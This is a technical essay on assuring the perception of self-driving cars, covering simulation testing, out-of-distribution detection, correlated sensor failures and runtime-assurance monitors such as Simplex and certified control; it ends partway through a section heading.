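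The project examined whether data are complete (include all the relevant conditions) and representative (include them in the right proportions). It identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, but no tool it tested could isolate even a few of them. Several methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, though experts had to interpret the results. The experiments on speech were not helpful. Galibert and colleagues explain that nobody can estimate completeness objectively without knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data should contain. Such knowledge is nearly attainable for ACAS Xu, which has a few numerical inputs with known ranges, but not for a city street.

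The project tested mathematical bounds on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The project also found that formal tools can mostly prove only local robustness properties, as pixel-norm certificates do. It recommends combining these tools with statistical tests and using the trained network's errors to decide which data to collect next. Those errors can reveal a missing attribute, but only after the network has failed on an example of it.

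EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask how applicants selected and labelled their data, and whether the tests cover abnormal and edge-case conditions. The MLEAP results suggest that the answers will depend largely on expert judgement.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Developers can also search for failures directly. They do this mostly in simulators, because trying every dangerous situation on real roads would be costly and risky (*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, 2026).

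Scenic, a programming language from Seshia's group, lets users describe a family of scenes in a few lines. A program might place a pedestrian at a junction and have her start to cross at any time between 7 and 15 seconds, with every value equally likely. VerifAI, the group's testing toolkit, picks values from these ranges, runs the simulation, checks a safety property and records the result. It can also use earlier results to choose the next test, which concentrates the search on dangerous regions.

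Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether failures found this way also happen in reality. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The tests varied when she starts, how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. The safety property required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated it.

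The 2% is not a failure rate for the road, because it depends on the ranges in the program.

### From the simulator to the test track

The team then repeated seven of the simulated tests at a test site in California, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform and a real car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. Two of the tests had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been clearly safe. Setting up took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

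| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The experiment shows that simulation can find real failures, but eight runs give only a rough estimate of what share of simulated failures recur in reality. The 95% confidence interval would be about 25% to 92% even if the runs were independent, and they were repetitions of only two tests.

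Despite the agreement in the safe cases, the simulated and real runs also differed widely. In the one test that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. In another test, the closest distance varied from 3 to 14 metres between track runs. Even when the team reran the simulations with conditions measured on the track, the real and simulated paths differed by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

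The team attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movement and one to perception. The perception failure, in which the system did not detect the dummy for at least a second, caused the collision. The detector used lidar, and simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real sensor. A simulator can therefore produce perception errors that would not occur on the road and miss others that would.

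### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors must handle two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, familiar objects look different, for instance because of fog. In a semantic shift, an object belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Most detectors compute a score for each image and flag the image if the score is beyond a threshold.

Confidence scores use the network's own output. A classifier gives each class a number and converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. If one image gets the numbers 4, 1 and 0 for "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%. If a second image gets 2, 1.5 and 1, they are 51%, 31% and 19%. A detector that requires at least 70% for the top class accepts the first image and flags the second as unfamiliar.

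Feature-distance methods use the values of neurons in a late layer. The Mahalanobis method computes the average and spread of these values for each class in the training data, then measures how far a new image is from the nearest class. A given distance counts as larger in directions where the training images vary little. The limits that Cheng and colleagues set on neuron values in the Audi network are a simpler version of this idea.

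Density models learn how probable each image is under the training data and flag improbable ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures unfamiliarity. A network that has only learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat. Its training doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish aeroplanes, so feature distance can fail too. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis method did barely better than guessing.

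Improving a density model of the familiar data does not necessarily improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags −2 as readily as 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far below zero would detect the unfamiliar numbers better.

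### How well they work

Researchers usually report two measures. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

Li and colleagues tested confidence-type scores on 14 networks, using the ImageNet photo collection as the familiar data. The average FPR95 was over 60%, so the detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar images. Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, a simple classifier trained on examples of both groups fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC when separating ImageNet from similar-looking unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because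 a more complex classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs on 56 trained versions of the same network design. The usual benchmark, OpenOOD, has "near" test sets, whose objects resemble the familiar classes, and "far" sets, such as pictures of textures. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) also uses a "full-spectrum" test, in which familiar objects in blurred pictures or drawings still count as familiar. That test is the closest to driving, where a car should not stop merely because a pedestrian appears in unusual light.

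Another approach is to predict a network's accuracy on a whole batch of unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained networks. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial blur and noise, but not reliably for complex real-world shifts.

### When detection can be learned

Fang and co-authors proved in 2022 that no method can learn out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in full generality, and extended the result in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as the training data increase, whatever the unfamiliar data are.

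No algorithm can reliably learn the best detector from familiar data alone if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose 1% of the familiar images are so foggy that they could equally show a known or an unknown object. The best detector accepts foggy images if unfamiliar images are almost never foggy, but rejects them if unfamiliar images are common and nearly all foggy. The training data contain only familiar images, so they are the same in both cases and can't show which rule is right.

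Fang and colleagues prove that, even when the two groups are separate, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem gives no guarantee for a realistic amount of data. The researchers also find favourable cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

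Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which does not require the same amount of data to suffice in every case. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but it does not help an assessor much, because the amount of data needed may depend on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has seen yet.

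### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would not catch every error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. Their image classifier was right on 94% of ordinary test pictures and on 80% after they noticeably brightened them. It is unclear whether the brightened pictures count as unfamiliar, but a detector that rejected them all would discard mostly correct answers.

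Guérin and colleagues used the true labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 combinations of networks and test sets. In most cases it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. The detector that was best at spotting unfamiliar images was not always the best at spotting errors. They therefore recommend judging a monitor by the errors it catches.

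Their result probably understates the problem for driving, because such tests contain a much larger share of unfamiliar images than driving does. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of an unknown class. A perfect OOD detector would catch 94% of the errors if the two kinds of image were equally common, but under 2% if only one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar.

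### False alarms at ten images a second

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazardous images and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. At ten images a second, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. If one image in a million is hazardous, there are about 10,500 false alarms for each correct one. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable and might cause crashes, and a human driver would soon ignore the warnings.

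Benchmarks usually set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. At ten images per second, flagging the other 5% causes a false alarm every two seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one in ten hours of driving, the detector could flag only one in 360,000 familiar images.

Developers can require several flagged images in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But an odd-looking billboard stays in view for many images and may trigger all of them. Waiting for three images also delays the response by at least a fifth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

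### Monitoring the conditions in which the network works

The best approach is to monitor whether the car is in conditions where tests have shown the network to be reliable, rather than whether each image looks unusual. Weather and light change slowly, so this monitor takes the network out of use for a stretch of road instead of raising an alarm every few seconds. The car then has to slow down, stop or hand over to a driver. An assessor can also check the network's measured error rate for each set of conditions, while an unfamiliarity score has no such rate.

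*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* builds a monitor of this kind. The study ran a standard object detector on 8,753 labelled driving images and recorded, for each image, whether the detector missed anything, along with the weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and sharpness. A learning procedure sorted the images into ten groups and produced a readable rule for each. The groups are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can partly belong to a group.

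The rules marked eight groups as reliable and two as unreliable. A typical example from one of the unreliable groups was a city street on a clear night, with very low brightness and contrast. The study used conditional rules to exclude both unreliable groups from the operational design domain (ODD). About 87% of the held-out images remained inside the ODD.

The study then tested the monitor on those images, counting a miss as hazardous if the overlooked object was in the area ahead of the car. The fuzzy monitor needlessly rejected only 3.2% of the images, but it detected none of the hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of the images. A neural-network monitor detected most of these misses but needlessly rejected 77% of the images.

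The study argues that the ODD had already removed the worst conditions, so the monitor had little to add. That may be true, but the 0.5% is only about eleven images, too few to tell. Another possible explanation is that weather and brightness don't predict which cars the detector will miss.

The study's safety case for the reduced ODD allows up to 5.1 hazardous misses per 10,000 images, or one every 2.2 kilometres at 40 km/h and ten images a second. This figure is very cautious because it counts every single-image miss as a crash, although the tracker tolerates several misses in a row. Even so, the evidence falls far short of showing a rate of one dangerous miss per 100 million kilometres.

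Monitoring conditions greatly reduces the number of separate alarms, but it only covers conditions someone has chosen to measure. On a clear, dry day with a mattress in the road, every measured attribute would be normal and the monitor would report that the network is reliable. A lidar or radar might still detect the mattress without having to recognise it.

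## Combining different sensors and testing whether they fail independently

Many developers combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because they expect one sensor to detect what another misses. How much this strengthens a safety claim depends on how often the sensors miss the same thing at the same time. When one condition makes several supposedly separate channels fail together, the result is called a common-cause failure.

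### How each sensor fails

Cameras record colour and fine detail, but they depend on outside light and do badly in darkness and glare. Lidar works equally well at night, though few of its pulses return from small or distant objects. Radar works through fog, rain and snow and measures speed directly, but its picture is much coarser. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes a talk by Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. In one example he gave, from a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside.

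Other conditions affect several sensors at once. A parked van hides a child from all three, and heavy spray weakens both camera and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults that freeze or delay data after the sensors record it but before the car combines it, and combined faults, such as bad weather together with a sensor that has shifted in its mount. Combined faults can look like ordinary clutter, so the car may accept them as objects.

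### Early fusion, late fusion and voting

In early fusion, one network takes in data from all the sensors and produces a single list of objects, so faint signs from two sensors can add up to a detection. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, and another program merges the networks' lists. A voting system also keeps the networks separate, but counts how many report an object.

An assessor can test an early-fusion network only as a whole. Its learned weights determine how much each sensor contributes at each place, and Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, point out that nobody can query those weights before deployment. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that a system designed to rely on all its sensors probably can't interpret the scene when one of them drops out. An assessor therefore can't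 assume that three sensors provide three independent channels.

When a car has two separate sensor channels, the rule for combining their outputs determines which errors affect braking. If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses one only when both channels do, but it also brakes for every false detection in either channel. If it brakes only when both agree, false detections rarely trigger braking, but a miss in either channel is enough to cause harm.

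A common compromise is to use three sensors and require two to agree. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Adjusted for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the vote fails, in about 1.1 encounters per 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, compared with the 1,000 used to test each sensor.

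That saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If the misses of each pair of sensors had a correlation of only 0.01, the vote would fail three to six times as often.

### Two channels that each miss one segment in 10,000

The running example allows one dangerous miss per 100 million one-kilometre segments. Suppose either a camera channel or a lidar channel can stop the car, and each has a dangerous miss in one of every 10,000 segments. If the misses are independent, both channels miss in one of every 100 million segments (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴), which meets the target.

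At 95% confidence, about 30,000 kilometres without a miss is enough to support the claim for each channel, or about 37,000 if the developer splits the 5% risk of error between the channels. Testing the whole car directly would take 300 million kilometres.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a kind of trailer that neither network recognises. Both channels then miss in about one segment in a million, which is 100 times too often. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels with the same miss rate *p*:

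P(both miss) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always miss together. In the example ρ is 0.01, so the first term is 100 times as large as the second.

The 30,000-kilometre test would almost certainly not expose the problem, because the chance of a joint miss over that distance is only 3%. Smaller shares are even harder to rule out:

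| Share of each channel's misses with a common cause | Both channels miss | Compared with the target | Distance without a joint miss that rules this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 segment in 100,000 | 1,000 times too often | 300,000 km |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 100 times | 3 million km |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 11 times | 27 million km |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million | twice | 150 million km |

Showing by testing that joint misses meet the target takes 300 million kilometres, the same distance as testing the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by analysing the correlation ρ. Even if ρ is zero, showing that it is no larger than *p* takes about 270 million segments.

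Redundancy still helps when the correlation is low but not zero. If the developer knows that ρ is at most 0.01, each channel needs a miss rate of about one in a million, which takes 3 million kilometres to show instead of 300 million. But the developer needs some reason other than road testing to believe that ρ is so low.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned perception. In the 1980s, some proposed having separate teams write several versions of a critical program and letting the versions vote. Engineers can often reasonably assume that hardware fails independently, because they can put the computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies. Programming errors, however, come from human reasoning, and different people can make the same mistake.

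In an experiment published in 1986, which Butler and Finelli summarise, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. Other researchers disputed details of the experiment, but later experiments confirmed the conclusion.

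Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that software versions fail independently at the very low rates critical systems need. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would then be hundreds of times too low. Experiments can reveal dependence strong enough to cause joint failures during a feasible test, but the absence of such failures is weak evidence about much lower rates.

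### Hard scenes and the beta-binomial model

Channels can fail together even if their developers share no code, data or staff, because some scenes are hard for every sensor. Suppose one segment in 100 has heavy spray. Each channel misses in one of 200 such segments and in one of 20,000 others, so its overall miss rate is still about one in 10,000. Within each kind of segment the misses are independent, but both channels miss in about one segment in 4 million, which is 25 times the target rate. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in spray.

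Berk and co-authors model this effect, according to Betschinske and colleagues. They start from a requirement on perception as a whole and derive what each sensor has to achieve. A binomial model treats the sensors' errors as independent, while a beta-binomial model allows for dependence by letting the miss probability vary from scene to scene according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The sensors are then independent only within a scene. For two sensors, this gives practically the same formula as above.

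If each of three sensors misses in one segment in 10,000 and the misses are independent, all three miss in one segment in a trillion. With ρ at 0.01, the beta-binomial model gives one in 50 million, which is twice the target rate. Adding the third sensor cuts joint misses by a factor of 50, compared with 10,000 under independence. The result depends on ρ and on the shape of the curve, and a feasible test gives little information about the rare scenes that matter most.

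Measuring each sensor separately in each kind of scene removes part of the dependence between sensor failures. Werling and colleagues found in experiments that sensor performance depends strongly on the scenario, which they treat as a common cause. For example, a stationary object may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one, so they estimate each sensor's miss rate for stationary objects alone. They also include dependencies outside perception. Rain shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. The method can account only for factors that the engineers have listed.

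### What learned channels have in common

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated in pairs of small image classifiers. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and using different network designs made almost no difference. Training on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, but also lowered accuracy. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network would catch only about four in ten of the first one's misses.

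Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still fell far short of independence. These were toy problems, and they caution that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

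Cao and colleagues provide data on real sensors. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and noted which detector found each object. Their counts make it possible to compare joint misses with what independence predicts:

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
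| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |

The miss rates are high partly because the data include distant and mostly hidden objects and count each moment separately. The sensors complement each other. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, for instance, but only 2.9% of trucks. Still, joint misses were more common in every row than independence predicts. Within 10 metres the correlation was about 0.16, which would make joint misses 1,600 times too frequent in the two-channel example. Nobody knows whether the much rarer misses of a finished product would be as strongly correlated.

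Several features of learned perception create dependence:

- **Training data and labels.** If neither channel's training data contain a certain kind of trailer, both may miss it. If the people who label the recordings overlook pedestrians behind railings, both networks learn to overlook them too.
- **Calibration.** The car has to know where each sensor points. If the lidar turns by one degree in its mount, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to the side. The merging program may then treat one pedestrian as two unconfirmed objects and reject both.
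- **A learned fusion stage.** If the network that merges the channels drops a correctly detected object in one segment in a million, the car misses the target by a factor of 100, however independent the sensors are.

Sensors may also have different jobs. Only the camera can detect the colour of a traffic light, so lidar and radar provide no backup for that task. Ferreira and Fallahi cite earlier work that calls this incomplete redundancy, and they require engineers to model common causes of failure separately.

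ISO 21448 lets developers set easier test targets for redundant channels if each channel can perform the function alone and the developers analyse whether the channels share ways of failing. Betschinske and colleagues think this approach works mostly for parts of a system, because a second, fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

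### Mobileye, Tesla and Waymo

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, relies most openly on independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), its proposal for provably safe vehicles, considers combining three separately engineered subsystems by majority vote. It bounds the vote's miss rate by 3*cp*², where *p* is each subsystem's miss rate and *c* limits how much more often two subsystems fail together than independence predicts. If *c* is close to 1, modest testing of each subsystem is enough. In the two-channel example, a common cause behind 1% of the misses makes *c* about 100, which separate tests of the channels cannot detect because they measure only *p*.

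Mobileye has since built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and it combines the two systems in its product. *True Redundancy* estimates that validation needs tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a car that fuses its sensors early. This reduction by a factor of about 10,000 matches the two-channel example with full independence, but the paper presents no measured correlation to support it. If ρ were 0.01, the reduction would be a factor of about 100, leaving millions of hours. Mobileye has a stronger argument for what happens when one channel breaks down, because the other can keep driving the car whether or not their misses are independent.

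Tesla robotaxis use only cameras. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and described such sensors as expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains that serving the American market would take millions of vehicles, so the price of each one matters. Musk also objects that the car has to choose between sensors when they disagree, which he calls sensor contention. But in 2021 he conceded that a higher-definition radar would be worth adding, according to Electrek.

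In October 2026, Musk said that hard-to-see pets were limiting Tesla's robotaxis at night (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). A lidar can detect a cat without street lighting, although a small animal may return few pulses.

Dolgov accepts that people drive with their eyes alone and that cameras are a reasonable choice for a system meant to match or assist human drivers. He argues that "weak sensing" makes progress level off too early for a car that should be much safer than a human driver. His examples show that lidar catches things cameras miss, but not how often this happens or where a camera-only system would stop improving.

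He also says that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other". The system first processes each sensor's data separately, then fuses the data into a single view. Waymo therefore can't use the independence argument to reduce testing, and has to show the failure rate of the whole system. Its hundreds of millions of driverless kilometres are enough to do this for injury crashes, but not yet for much rarer failures.

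Tesla can't use the independence argument either, because it has only one kind of sensor. It also has far less driverless mileage, which Electrek puts at 380,000 miles by August 2026. Even with no dangerous misses, that distance would support a claim of only about one dangerous miss per 200,000 kilometres, 500 times the target rate.

### Checking the sensors against each other

Separate channels also let the car check for errors while driving. If the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar shows empty road in the same place, at least one of them is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, organise such comparisons into a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the components whose failure could explain its result.

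One of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar, which agree with each other, a single camera fault explains the results, so the algorithm identifies the camera as faulty. With only two sensors, it could detect a fault but not determine which sensor had it. The researchers also derive limits on how many simultaneous faults a given set of tests can identify.

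The researchers tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, the open-source driving system, by recreating several realistic failures. Some of the algorithms identified faults more accurately than common alternatives and gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. The checks typically took less than 5 milliseconds. Because the researchers chose the failures, the results do not show what share of faults the method would catch on the road.

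Comparing two sensors can reveal a missed object only if one of them found it. The nuScenes counts give a rough idea of how often that happens. Within 10 metres, only one detector missed the object in 23.9% of cases, and both missed it in 5.2%. A perfect comparison would therefore reveal about 82% of the objects that at least one detector missed. Beyond 50 metres, it would reveal only 28%. A disagreement rate of 23.9% is also far too high for the car to brake every time, so it would have to wait until a disagreement lasted for several images.

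In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several perception models process the scene, and a voter excludes any model whose output differs strongly from the others before the system fuses the results. This removes a single faulty model, but if two of three models have learned the same mistake from the same labels, the voter excludes the correct one.

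## Limiting how much safety depends on learned perception

Engineers can try to make perception errors rarer, or they can design the vehicle so that the errors do less harm. Runtime assurance reduces the harm by letting the learned system drive while a simpler, trusted monitor overrides it when it is about to cause harm. If the monitor always acted in time, the car could fail to detect a pedestrian and still avoid hitting her.

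### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows a design called Simplex. Danbing Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and Lui Sha later summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*. The design has three parts:

1. A complex controller normally drives the vehicle. It can include neural networks that nobody can verify.
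2. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, keeps the vehicle safe but may do little else. In a car it might only brake.
3. A switch decides at each step which controller is in charge.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains when the switch must hand control from the complex controller to the simple one. Engineers first define the safe states, such as those in which the car touches nothing. They then identify the recovery region, which contains the states from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe. A car driving at 50 km/h towards a wall 5 metres away is in a safe state but outside the recovery region, because no brakes can stop it in time. The complex controller may therefore stay in charge only if its next command cannot take the vehicle out of the recovery region.

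For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the recovery region is

*d* > *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *T* the time before the brakes take effect (including the wait for the next check), and *b* the deceleration. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with *T* = 0.5 seconds and *b* = 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 7 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking. If the measured distance can be up to 1 metre too long, the switch has to act when the measured distance falls to 22 metres.

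The guarantee depends on these numbers. If the road is wet and *b* is only 4, a car that switches 21 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 33 km/h. The formula also leaves out obstacles that appear suddenly. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead immediately puts the car outside the recovery region, and neither controller can avoid her.

### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, sets out requirements for designs of this kind, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It adds an input manager, which checks data for impossible or inconsistent values before the monitor uses them. It also separates the outer limit, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, where the monitor hands over to a recovery function. In the car example, the outer limit is contact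 with the obstacle and the threshold is 22 metres.

The designer has to calculate the conditions that the system covers:

coverage = (conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble) ∩ (conditions in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe)

The aircraft may use the complex function only within this overlap. ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

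The approach lets developers use components that they could not certify by traditional methods, and upgrade them later with fewer changes to the approval. But Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the task they protect would normally require.

ASTM's main example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the unassured component. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, steers it away and then returns control to the pilot.

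### Why the monitor has trouble seeing

An aircraft can carry a map of the terrain, but no map shows a stopped lorry or a pedestrian, so a car's monitor has to get *d* from sensors. If the monitor uses the same network as the complex controller and that network misses a pedestrian, the switch won't react to the pedestrian. Jackson and colleagues therefore object that the standard Simplex design still relies on correct perception, even though perception in cars is more complicated and error-prone than control.

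Giving the monitor its own simple perception creates another problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor can't meet three goals at once: being verifiable, intervening only when necessary, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. For example, a monitor that brakes only when more than 10% of the lidar points are close will miss a motorcycle that covers less of the view, but a lower threshold will make it brake for snowflakes. Telling motorcycles from snowflakes takes a more complicated program, which is harder to verify.

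### A simple lidar detector

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless gives the monitor its own detector, limited to what avoiding a collision requires. The detector doesn't need to determine whether an obstacle is a person or a lorry, only how close it is and which part of the road it blocks. Placing the obstacle too close is harmless for avoiding collisions, but placing it too far away is dangerous, so that error needs a strict limit.

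Their monitor uses an existing lidar algorithm that involves no learning. The algorithm goes up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. The slope is near zero on a flat road and near 90 degrees on an upright surface. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

Because the rule is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it detects. It always detects an upright obstacle on flat ground if two beams in a column hit it. With 64 beams spread evenly over 20 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 28 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so at least two will hit any upright obstacle taller than about 55 centimetres. A person lying in the road might be hit by only one beam, and detection would then depend on where that beam landed.

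The proof assumes that every beam returns from the first solid surface it meets. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can break this assumption, and so can fog. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that lidar range falls to a tenth in haze and to a hundredth in dense fog. For a lidar with a range of 75 metres, the stopping formula above then gives these speed limits:

| Air | Lidar range | Highest safe speed |
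|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 m | 104 km/h |
| Haze | 7.5 m | 24 km/h |
| Dense fog | 0.75 m | 0 km/h |

This clearly links a sensor's limits to the operational design domain, though the car also needs a reliable way to measure visibility. Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation by making the neural detector miss obstacles. Their theorem covers missed obstacles but sets no limit on false detections, which are the main concern of Jackson and colleagues.

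### Certified control

Jackson's group, at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, has the main system do the difficult work, so the monitor only has to check the result. The main system, which can use neural networks, selects lidar points as evidence that the road ahead is clear. It sends the monitor a certificate containing these points and the proposed action. The lidar unit digitally signs its readings, so the main system can't include fake ones.

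Each lidar point is evidence that the straight line from the sensor to that point was empty. The monitor checks three things:

- **Distance:** no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points reach the edges of the lane's cross-section.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

If all three hold, the lane within the stopping distance contains no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps. In snow, the main system leaves out the points that came from snowflakes, and the rest are usually dense enough. If it also wrongly leaves out the points from a fallen branch, the gap is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

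The researchers tested the idea on a car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way. When the researchers changed the main system so that it ignored the cables, the monitor blocked the car. They proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The main system's part has 2,162 lines, but 2,064 of these belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the comparison is a poor guide to the size of a real driving system.

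The guarantee covers only size and position. A paper bag leaves the same gap in the points as a rock, and a tall, thin pole can fit between the points. The certificate also describes a single moment, so it doesn't show that a pedestrian is walking towards the lane. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues add the speed of each object to the certificate. Their monitor signalled for emergency braking in a simulation based on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle.

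Certified control can also stop the car on a clear road if a bug prevents the main system from producing a good certificate. It requires a main system that can provide evidence for its decisions, which a single network that turns images directly into steering commands may not be able to do.

### Monitored taxiing

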